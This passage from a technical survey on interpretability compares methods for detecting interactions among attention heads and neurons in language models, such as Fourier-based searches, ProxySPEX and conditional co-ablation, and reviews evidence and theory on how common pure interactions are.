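If each mask setting is +1 for on and −1 for off, the output is a sum with one term for each group S. Each term is a Fourier coefficient c(S) times the product of the group's settings. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups. But after we subtract the average output, the squared coefficients add up to the output's variance, so at most 100 groups can each explain at least 1% of it.

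Kushilevitz and Mansour (1991), in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*, showed how to find these few groups without listing the rest. Their algorithm sorts groups into buckets and discards whole buckets at once.

1. Put all groups that contain head 1 in one bucket and all other groups in a second.
2. Estimate the weight of each bucket, which is the sum of c(S)² over its groups.
3. Discard every bucket whose weight is below 1% of the variance, since no group in it can reach 1%.
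4. Split each remaining bucket by whether its groups contain head 2, and continue in this way through all the heads.

At most 100 buckets survive each round, so 144 rounds require at most 28,800 weights. If the output is a single parity, only one bucket survives each round, however many components the parity has.

Estimating a weight requires chosen masks. Suppose the search has dealt with the first k heads, and every group in a bucket contains the same subset U of them. The researcher draws random settings b for the remaining heads and two separate random settings, a and a′, for the first k. If V is the output, then

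bucket weight = average of V(a, b) × V(a′, b) × (product of a over U) × (product of a′ over U)

For a fixed b, averaging over a keeps only the terms of V that belong to this bucket, and averaging over a′ does the same, which gives the square of the sum of those terms. Averaging over b then removes the cross terms and leaves the sum of squares. The two runs in each pair must have the same mask on every remaining head. Independent random masks almost never match on a hundred heads, so passive data can't supply such pairs.

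To detect a weight of 1% at five times the sampling error, the bucket search needs roughly 250,000 pairs of runs per round, or 72 million runs in total, which would take about eight days at a hundred runs a second. A cumulant screen needs only about 21,000 runs to find a pair of heads that explains 0.1% of the variance, so it is far better for pairs. The bucket search is more useful for large groups, because 144 heads form about 770 trillion groups of ten, too many to test one by one.

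Kang and colleagues' SPEX method uses a sparse Fourier transform to look for the same coefficients with far fewer runs. Such a transform creates buckets by tying the settings of different components together. For example, a researcher could give each of 100 components a random eight-bit code and use 256 masks, one for each eight-bit number. A component is off in a mask if its code and the mask's number have an odd number of 1s in common.

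Some groups then have the same product of settings in all 256 masks. Their coefficients add up in one bucket, and the 256 runs give each bucket's total but not the separate coefficients. If a bucket contains only one large coefficient, the researcher can find its group by flipping one component at a time and rerunning all 256 masks. The bucket's total changes sign exactly when the flipped component belongs to the group.

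Flipping 100 components one at a time would take 100 reruns. With an error-correcting code, about 35 patterns of simultaneous flips are enough to identify any group of up to five components. When several large coefficients share a bucket, the researcher can subtract those already identified in other buckets or start again with new codes.

Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to search 100 components for interactions in groups of up to five, of which there are about 79 million. The method assumes that few coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups. It doesn't require any member of a group to have an effect by itself, so it can find pure interactions. But its masks switch off about half the components, and doing this across a whole model would usually break it.

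### ProxySPEX

Running a large model twenty thousand times takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it assumes a form of heredity, in which a group with a large coefficient contains smaller groups that also have large coefficients. The method has four steps.

1. Run the model under random masks that keep each component with probability one half.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees, which predict the output from the mask. The prediction is a sum of many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
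3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. In two of the test tasks, about 200 were enough.
4. Refit these coefficients to the original data by regression, if that improves predictions on held-out masks.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and needs no further runs. Each split in a tree has one branch for when a component is on and one for when it is off. The average of the two branches is the part that doesn't involve the component, and half their difference is the part multiplied by its setting.

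Take a tree that returns 1 when heads 1 and 2 are both on and 0 otherwise. With head 1 on, it returns ½ + ½M₂, where M₂ is the setting of head 2. With head 1 off, it returns 0. The average and half the difference are both ¼ + ¼M₂, so the whole tree is

¼ + ¼M₂ + M₁(¼ + ¼M₂) = ¼ + ¼M₁ + ¼M₂ + ¼M₁M₂

A mask screen uses the last coefficient as the pair's score. On sentiment classification and image captioning, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to explain the outputs equally well.

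Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to their head ablations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They measured accuracy on the history questions under 5,000 random masks for each of three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32). They fitted ProxySPEX and a LASSO, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, to these data. They then used each fitted model to select the heads to keep at several levels of pruning. As a third method, they tried 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the best.

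On 111 further questions, the heads that ProxySPEX selected gave higher accuracy than either alternative at every level. The LASSO is a linear model, so it can already represent any effect that a head has regardless of the others, and the advantage over it probably comes from interactions. But the test is small, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

The fitted coefficients also separate single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions accounted for a larger share in deeper layers, and the increase was clearest for interactions within a layer. Part of this share may arise because ablating a head rescales the remaining heads in its layer. If 16 of a layer's heads are on, ablating one increases the output of the other 15 by about 7%. The rescaling is the same at all depths, so it doesn't obviously explain why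 the share grows with depth.

ProxySPEX works badly when large groups matter and their subgroups don't. Butler and colleagues showed this with a synthetic function made of ten random groups of five features, with no effects from smaller groups. Boosted trees share the weakness that Cordell described in single decision trees, which split on one variable at a time. The head study is therefore evidence that heads interact, but it provides little evidence about whether some heads act only through interactions.

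### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who already knows part of a mechanism doesn't need masks that remove half the model. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, starts with a known primary set of components and looks for their backups. It ablates every other component twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set also ablated. The score is

size of the effect with the primary set ablated − size of the effect in the intact model

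Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by computing the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by its original probability. They then average this variance over prompts. Raising all logits equally, which doesn't change the model's probabilities, gives a size of zero. The measure doesn't require knowing the right answer.

A small example illustrates the proof that intact-model scores can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Let q be 1 if the primary component is on and 0 if it is ablated, let b be the same for the backup, and let

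output = q + (1 − q)b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the slope of the output with respect to b, which is 1 − q, is zero. When q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Ablating the primary set changes a component's effect by the sum of all the component's interactions with members of that set, including interactions among three or more components. For 141 candidate heads and three primary heads, measuring this sum takes 283 ablated runs per prompt, compared with 567 for the pair interactions alone. However, interactions can cancel out in the sum, and the sum doesn't show which primary head a backup supports.

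### Tests on eight backup heads

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John. They used the three name mover heads as the primary set and checked how highly each method ranked the eight documented backups among the remaining 141 heads. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

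| Score | State of the model | Needs the name movers? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | No | 0.603 |
| Best slope-based score | Intact | No | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | Name movers ablated | Yes | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output size | Intact | Yes | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | Yes | 0.941 |

The figure in the fourth row is surprisingly high for a method that ablates nothing. It is consistent with the proof about dormant backups, which covers only scores that consider each component by itself. The figure is high partly because of depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, it falls to 0.776, while conditional co-ablation still reaches 0.909.

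Despite the probability of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups. The other four may include unlabelled backups.

The labels also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the same three name movers. As a check, Gong and colleagues made a second list without ablating the name movers. They found five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little to the answer in the intact model. Three of these were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the five heads, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

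Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three influential heads would make the same candidates look important. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change in output. With these as the primary set, the average score was 0.40, below chance, so the result depends on which heads the researcher removes.

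Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by ablating the name movers and freezing selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond. Ablating the name movers alone lowered the logit difference between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by another 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation instead lowered it by another 0.90. For random sets of eight heads, the additional drop averaged 0.27 but varied widely.

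But freezing the eight heads with the highest slope-based scores caused a loss of 1.36, and none of them was a documented backup. A large loss shows that the heads' responses help the model, but it doesn't show that the heads are backups. Freezing a negative name mover, for instance, would also cause a loss if the head would otherwise have suppressed the right answer less.

The heads' direct contributions suggest that this reduction in opposition is important. Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits of direct support for the right name. The documented backups increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads went from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16, so slightly more than half of the compensation came from heads that aren't on the backup list. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' argument that much apparent self-repair is reduced opposition. Normalisation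 explains little of the score, because holding it fixed left the backups with about 80% of their growth and improved the ranking to 0.983.

The method's main limitation is that it requires a known primary set. One name mover is enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowers the result to 0.74.

The evidence from other circuits is also weaker. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads together with each method's ten top-ranked heads. Averaged over model families, the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused 6.70 times as much damage as randomly chosen heads. The best slope-based score, which uses only the intact model, reached 6.86 times. In tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the correlation between a head's score and the damage from freezing it was positive but averaged only 0.12.

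### Three backups that seem not to respond

In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, ablating the name movers changed the effects of three of the eight backups (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) by at most 0.02 logits. It is unclear how a method based on growth in effect could then rank the backups so well.

It may simply rank those three low, since the standard score leaves about two of the eight heads outside its top twenty. But a variant that divides the two effects instead of subtracting them places all eight in the top twenty, so by that measure all eight probably responded more than most.

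The choice of ablation might explain the difference. Gong and colleagues replaced activations with zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from prompts with three new names. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with averages, resampled activations and random noise, the results were between 0.961 and 0.974, so the ranking doesn't depend on zero ablation. But these replacements all came from sentences that repeat a name, or imitated activations from such sentences, so none of them tests the effect of replacing the repeated name with three different ones.

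The choice of output is a more likely explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the logit difference between the two names, while conditional co-ablation measures changes across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the measured effect was along the difference between the two names. A head's effect on other tokens could grow a lot without changing the logit difference.

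The two studies agree fairly well when they use the same output. Gong and colleagues found that the average damage to the logit difference from ablating one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 once the name movers were removed. An average increase of 0.056 is compatible with three heads not changing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that other backups did respond, including L10H2, L10H6 (an increase of 0.10) and L11H9 (0.07). Measuring both outputs under both kinds of ablation for these eight heads would settle the question and take only minutes of computation.

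### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Conditional co-ablation looks only for components that matter more after others fail. Stochastic Hi-Fi, by Aghilar and colleagues, tries to distinguish several kinds of relation between components. It measures how much turning on one component lowers the model's loss for every setting of the other components under study, then divides the largest of these reductions into three parts.

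- The unique part, U, is the smallest gain under any setting.
- The redundant part, R, is the gain when all the others are off, minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic part, S, is the largest gain, minus the gain when all the others are off.

The table applies these definitions to the four rules for two components, treating a higher output as better.

| Rule | Gain with the other off | Gain with the other on | U | R | S |
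|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Addition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The names fit AND, OR and addition well. Exclusive-or gets a large redundant part, which is misleading because neither input can replace the other. If ablation instead replaces an input with a random bit and the loss counts wrong answers, neither input helps without the other, so exclusive-or becomes purely synergistic.

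Aghilar and colleagues base their objection to pair scores on a theorem about three-way parity with random bits of this kind. Each input has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2, and a single pair score of zero or ±1/4 can't represent all three parts.

The theorem does not hold for every version of the Shapley–Taylor index, an extension of the Shapley value to groups, which it lists among the scores that give zero. By the formula in Butler and colleagues, a version that stops at pairs gives each pair ±1/6, because it divides the three-way effect of ±1/2 equally among the three pairs. The pair scores are zero only if the index also covers triples, and the triple then gets its own score. The three parts show that an input acts through synergy but not which other inputs it needs, so Aghilar and colleagues also compute synergy and redundancy scores for each pair.

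In their study of ten heads in GPT-2 small, the strongest synergy was between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads. Synergy scores averaged 0.383 and redundancy scores averaged 0.003. This agrees with the serial dependence that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between the same types of head.

A larger analysis of 26 heads is harder to interpret because the redundancy score evidently includes opposition as well as substitution. Among the examples that Aghilar and colleagues highlight, pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head had the strongest redundancy. But these two types of head do different jobs, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that they oppose each other.

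Aghilar and colleagues also report that ordinary patching barely detects three heads with large synergistic parts, including the name mover L9H9. However, their patching score restores one head while the other nine stay ablated, so it misses heads that have an effect only when all of them are intact (an AND). Vaidyanathan and colleagues did detect L9H9 and L4H11, another of the three, by noising the intact model. The result from Aghilar and colleagues is therefore not evidence that single ablation misses these heads.

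Computing time limits the method to short lists of components. Evaluating all 1,024 masks of ten heads took about 21 minutes on one processor, for five samples of prompts. Each additional head doubles the time, so twenty heads would take about 15 days. Sampling the masks is faster but overestimates the unique part, because the sample may omit the setting with the smallest gain.

### Shapley values and corrected slopes

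Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2020, averages a neuron's effect over many sets of other neurons. Like other averages of this kind, it detects redundancy but misses two-way exclusive-or. It also gives only one number per neuron, so it doesn't show which neurons interact.

Other methods correct slope-based estimates for interactions. Kramár and colleagues developed GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution. This helps when a later layer's response cancels a component's direct effect. GIM, a 2025 method from Edin and colleagues, also modifies the backward pass to reduce distortions from self-repair.

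Such corrections help little in finding dormant backups, while changing the model's state helps much more. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, GradDrop raised the result for the eight backup heads only from 0.650 to 0.665. Taking the difference between the same score before and after ablating the name movers raised it to 0.938.

### Requirements, costs and blind spots

| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost | What it can miss |
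|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket search | Chosen masks and a few strong groups | 72 million runs for 144 heads, at 1% of variance | Interactions spread over many weak groups |
| SPEX | Designed masks and a few strong, small groups | 20,000 runs for 100 components | Large groups and many weak interactions |
| ProxySPEX | Random masks and interactions with strong subgroups | About a tenth of the runs for SPEX | Pure interactions |
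| Conditional co-ablation | A known primary set | Two runs per candidate per prompt; six minutes for 1,024 heads in an 8-billion-parameter model | Backups of unknown mechanisms, and components that matter less after the primary set fails |
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | A short list of components | 2ⁿ masks for n components | Components outside the list, and the difference between redundancy and opposition |
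| Neuron Shapley | Many sets of neurons | Many runs per neuron | Exclusive-or pairs, and the identity of partners |
| GradDrop | Slopes from the intact model | One backward pass per layer | Dormant backups |

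## How common are components that act only through interactions?

ProxySPEX can miss pure interactions, but this matters little if trained networks rarely contain them. Nobody seems to have counted them in a real network. The evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns network inputs rather than components.

### Hierarchy among interactions between words

Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX after measuring how often strong interactions contain interactions among fewer inputs that are also strong. They took 20 samples from two tasks, rating film reviews and matching images to captions, and masked random sets of words or image patches. They then used SPEX, which doesn't assume this hierarchy, to estimate Fourier coefficients until these explained over 90% of the variance in the output.

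Butler and colleagues' measure, the direct subset rate, starts from a list of the groups with the k largest coefficients. Removing each member of a group in turn gives a set of smaller groups, and the group's score is the share of these that are also on the list. The rate is the average score, with the empty group scoring 1 by convention. For example, if the list contains the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three score 1 and {1,3} scores ½, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The rate is then 7/8. In both tasks, it was above 80% for every k they tried.

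AND and OR produce high rates. If z is +1 for a word that is present and −1 for a masked one, (1 + z)/2 is 1 or 0, and the AND of three words is

(1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)(1 + z₃)/8

Multiplying this out gives each of the eight groups, from the empty one to the full triple, a coefficient of 1/8. OR also has all eight groups. Parity is ½ + ½z₁z₂z₃, which has the triple but no pairs or single words.

| Function of three words | Groups with a coefficient | Direct subset rate |
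|---|---|---|
| AND | All eight | 100% |
| OR | All eight | 100% |
| 1 + z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | Four | 71% |
| Parity | Two | 50% |

A rate of 80% is weaker evidence against pure interactions than it looks, because single words automatically score 1 whenever the empty group is on the list. A list with the empty group, 79 single words and 20 pairs would have a rate of 80% even if no member of any pair were on the list by itself. Also, if most single words are on the list, a pair chosen at random will score well too.

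The measurement also masked inputs, and attention heads or neurons might interact differently. Even if they follow the same pattern, single ablation could still miss many of them, because OR has a perfect rate even though ablating one of its inputs has no effect.

### Additive models of many ablations

If the effects of components add, a model with one weight per component should predict what happens when many are removed. In 2024, Shah and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers and the language models mentioned earlier. They compared predictions from the fitted weights with those made by adding up single-ablation effects.

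| Model | Components | Share ablated | Correlation, fitted weights | Correlation, single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In an exactly additive network, both columns would be close to 1. The fitted weights predict better because they reflect each component's effect when many others are missing, whereas single ablations measure it in the intact model. Ablating 10% of the vision transformer (ViT-B/16) instead of 5% lowered the two correlations to 0.58 and 0.39. So interactions matter in these models, although some of the error in the fitted predictions comes from estimating tens of thousands of weights from a limited number of runs.

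Later studies of fewer components found that additive models fit better. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a picture and blocked the image information reaching random sets of heads. An additive model explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model. Yet in 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the logit. Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate for the missing one. A simpler explanation, that many heads each contribute a little, can't be complete. If the effects were purely additive, the fitted weights and single ablations would rank the heads the same way, but the fitted weights picked out smaller sufficient sets of heads.

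*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) reports an even better fit for refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B. After a simple correction, an additive model explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions, and adding pair terms did not detectably improve it. But pair terms did help on GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task, especially the one between name movers and negative name movers.

The number of components the masks remove affects how much we can learn about pure interactions from these results, because exclusive-or has marginal effects unless each component is off half the time. The table shows what share of the output's variance an additive model can explain for two components.

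| Rule | Half of components ablated | 5% of components ablated |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 67% | 97% |
| OR | 67% | 10% |
| Exclusive-or | 0% | 90% |

When masks turn off half the components, the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained is an upper limit on what pure interactions contribute. It is not a limit when masks turn off only 5%, because an additive model then fits exclusive-or almost as well as it fits AND. A good fit at 5% is also weak evidence about OR, which affects the output only when both components are off, and that rarely happens at 5%.

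### Tests on selected pairs

For each prompt, *Perturbation Probing* compared the sum of the interactions between neuron pairs with what the single-neuron effects left unexplained. The two were only weakly correlated, so the interactions together did not consistently explain this remainder. Individual interactions could still be large, because positive and negative ones cancel in a sum.

The bigger problem is that the paper chose neurons with high individual scores. A neuron's score is how strongly its output weights favour the behaviour, multiplied by how much its activation changes when the prompt changes. A neuron that affects the answer only through later neurons can score near zero, however important it is. The pairs in Qwen3-4B came from 20 of its roughly 350,000 neurons.

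*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, has the same limitation. It tested three pairs of heads already known to be informative and found that ablating both heads in a pair did 1.4 to 1.7 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. If the damage is measured by KL divergence, as elsewhere in that analysis, the extra damage may not reflect an interaction in the logits. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so two equal logit changes that add without interacting produce a ratio of 2.

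Gong and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2 small's three name mover heads and their eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 predicted from single ablations. For a random set of eleven heads, which weren't selected for large effects, the effects were approximately additive. Strong interactions are therefore probably concentrated in particular groups of heads. But eleven heads contain only 55 of the model's 10,296 pairs, so a random set would usually miss a rare interacting pair.

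Testing pairs chosen at random would give a less biased estimate. If 3,000 random pairs of neurons showed no pure interaction, the true share would probably be below 0.1%. Llama-3-8B could still have up to about 100 million such pairs.

### Why training favours interactions with smaller parts

Theory also gives reason to expect few pure interactions. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. When the target is parity, the gradient gives an untrained network very little information, because knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the output.

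Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three variables hidden among d inputs:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

A network learning h₂ can first learn z₁, which makes z₁z₂ easier to find, and then z₁z₂z₃. A function has the merged-staircase property if its groups can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new variable. h₂ has this property, but h₁ doesn't. According to the theorem, a network can learn a function from a number of samples proportional to d only if the function has this property. Apart from rare special cases, every function with the property can be learned from that many samples.

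The theorem assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained in the mean-field regime using each sample once. It also assumes that the input variables are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as the total number of input variables, d, grows.

The original staircase property, from 2021, is close to the direct subset rate. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as requiring every listed group of two or more variables to contain another listed group with one fewer variable. The direct subset rate measures the share of these smaller groups that are listed, whereas a staircase needs only one of them.

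Networks can learn functions without a staircase, but more slowly. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a function's leap as the largest number of new variables the network must learn at once, given the best possible order. They conjecture that training on d inputs takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, with a minimum of about d. With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, a staircase would take 100 steps, parity of three variables 10,000 and parity of four a million.

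For exclusive-or, which has a leap of 2, the conjecture also gives about 100 steps. If the conjecture is right, training strongly disfavours large parities but hardly disfavours exclusive-or. The proof covers only some functions of normally distributed inputs, and only a network with one hidden layer whose layers are trained separately. In a simulation with 100 inputs that were −1 or +1, a network trained in the ordinary way learned groups one after another, with long plateaus before the larger leaps.

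These results are about inputs and apply to components only by analogy. A later layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs, so it may learn to use individually useful activations before useful parities. But activations are rarely independent or evenly balanced. Imbalance gives a parity's inputs marginal effects, so the parity is easier to learn but is no longer a pure interaction. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities under suitably uneven input distributions.

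### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers have a further difficulty with parity over long inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this through average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, the average sensitivity is n for parity, roughly √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

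They prove that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must be fragile. For long inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights changes the output by a mean squared amount of at least

average sensitivity / (2n) − a term that shrinks rapidly with the model's width

The first term is ½ for parity at any input length, but approaches zero for a majority vote as the input grows. Gradient descent is unlikely to find or keep such a fragile solution. The theorem assumes that the dimension of the activation vectors is more than 12 times the number of layers, and that the output lies between −1 and 1. It applies in the limit of infinitely long inputs of random bits.

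Transformers have trouble with parity mainly because it is hard to learn. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity at every length, but also constructs a four-layer transformer that can, using realistic components.

None of this rules out pure interactions among a few variables. If a parity involves only k bits of the input, its average sensitivity is k, so the first term is k/(2n), which approaches zero as the input length n grows. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn such sparse parities well. Writing out intermediate steps also removes the difficulty with long inputs. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each step is the parity of two earlier values, so a long parity becomes a series of exclusive-ors.

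### The interaction bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found a different pattern in what networks learn. They measured the interaction between two input variables, such as image patches, with m other variables present and the rest masked. They call m the "order" of the interaction, so a high-order interaction still involves only one pair of variables.

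In models of images, text, 3D shapes and tables, pairs of variables interacted strongly when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other variables were present, and weakly when about half were. Deng and colleagues attribute this to training. There are far more possible contexts (sets of other variables present) of medium size than small or large ones, so the learning signals from different medium-sized contexts tend to cancel. Their theorem assumes that these signals average zero, and predicts that interaction strength falls with the square root of the number of contexts. To match the data, they had to assume that the models have far fewer effective variables than actual ones.

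The measurement could produce some of this pattern. Deng and colleagues average a pair's interaction over contexts before taking its absolute value. If the interactions in different contexts were independent and averaged zero, the result would also shrink with the square root of the number of contexts.

Pure interactions can produce the same curve. In parity of three variables, the interaction between two of them changes sign with the third, so its average is large in very small or very large contexts and zero when half the other variables are present. A mixture of AND and OR groups would also give a dip in the middle. The bottleneck is therefore not evidence that pure interactions are rare. If components behave like inputs, it suggests that a screen's signal may be weakest when half the components are masked.

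### Networks trained on parity and modular addition

Networks can learn pure interactions between inputs when the task requires them. Paren trained small MLPs and transformers on parities of about half of the d input bits, so the networks also had to learn which bits mattered. The MLPs improved steadily with more data. The transformers handled wrong labels better but did poorly on large parities, even with plenty of data. The comparison is not exact, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

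Modular addition is a similar task. If two numbers are independent and uniformly distributed, neither alone says anything about the remainder of their sum after division by 113. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer had learned this task. It converts the numbers to sines and cosines and combines them with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

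Each term on the right is a product of something computed from the first number and something computed from the second.

But a pure interaction between inputs doesn't require an interaction between components, as the two-neuron exclusive-or network shows. The neurons in an MLP with one hidden layer never interact, even if the network computes a large parity perfectly, because neurons can interact only if something nonlinear comes after them, such as another hidden layer.

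Researchers would have to plant interaction-only components in a network to find out whether a search method can detect them. The closest published experiment is probably *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which trained small MLPs on exclusive-or and enumerated every possible circuit inside them. Many circuits computed the function perfectly, and in one network, two candidate algorithms could be matched to the neurons in 159 equally good ways. The difficulty was that too many explanations fit, not that a mechanism was hidden, and the study did not test whether ablating neurons one at a time would miss any of them.

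No published study appears to have planted an exclusive-or between two components of a network and then checked which methods find it. Butler and colleagues planted interactions without lower-order terms, but in a mathematical formula. Chen and colleagues' toy transformer contained AND and OR gates but no exclusive-or.
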